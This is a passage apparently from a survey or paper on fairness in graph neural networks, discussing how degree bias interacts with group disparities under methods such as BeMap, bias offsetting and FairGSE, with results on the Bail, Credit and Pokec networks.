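| Bail | 4.40 ± 0.15 | 6.13 ± 0.13 | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| Credit | 14.34 ± 0.64 | 15.45 ± 0.84 | 75.0% | 75.8% |

Favouring hubs raised ΔSP on all four networks, which is consistent with hubs spreading sensitive information, but only the increase on Bail is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on Bail also rose by more than three points and ΔEO fell from 3.29 to 2.78, so the larger ΔSP may partly reflect real differences in the labels. Hubs in Bail are also defendants who resemble many others, not people with many friends. The experiment is suggestive, but it does not measure whether predictions became more equal across degrees or less equal.

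BeMap may narrow the gap on the Pokec networks partly by reducing degree. More than two thirds of Pokec-n users have no neighbour from the other region, so BeMap cannot balance their neighbourhoods and mostly shrinks them. A user with 100 neighbours, all from the same region, keeps 25. Averaging over a quarter as many people doubles the noise in the result, which makes the user's region harder to infer but can also make the user's label harder to predict.

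The balancing rule can affect degree even more strongly. Taken literally, it leaves a user who has ten friends from their own region and one from the other with only that one friend, because the user already counts as a member of their own region. A user with ten friends from their own region and none from the other keeps four. Some well-connected people could therefore lose most of the benefit of their links. This would narrow the accuracy gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes, but only by making predictions worse for high-degree nodes.

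Bias offsetting could have the opposite effect. A person who is the closest match for many people in the other group takes over links from all of them and may become a new hub. The average degree stays at 16.53, but it does not measure how unequal the degrees have become.

Of these methods, only FairGSE includes both degree and group membership in its objective. It learns link weights that maximize an entropy with two parts. The first is largest when all members of a group have the same degree, and the second rewards links between groups. Ye and colleagues report a ΔSP of 0.96 ± 0.25 percentage points on Pokec-z, compared with 2.28 ± 1.75 for an ordinary network. Their ablations do not separate the two parts, so the benefit of more equal degrees is unknown. They also prove an upper limit on ΔSP, but for two groups of equal size the limit is at least 1.41, which is uninformative because ΔSP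 cannot exceed 1.

In principle, adding links to low-degree nodes can reduce both biases, provided that the new neighbours balance the groups and tend to share the node's label. In the fourth section's second illustration, where 80% of neighbours belonged to a node's own group, having four neighbours instead of one halved the noise but doubled ΔSP. If two of the four neighbours come from each group, the noise is still halved but ΔSP is zero.

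Researchers could test this by training four models on a network of people: one without changes, one with a remedy for degree bias, one with a remedy for group gaps and one with both. For each model, they would report accuracy, positive predictions and false positive rates by group at every degree level. The results for the two models with a single remedy would show whether helping poorly connected people also narrows group gaps, and whether narrowing those gaps also helps poorly connected people.
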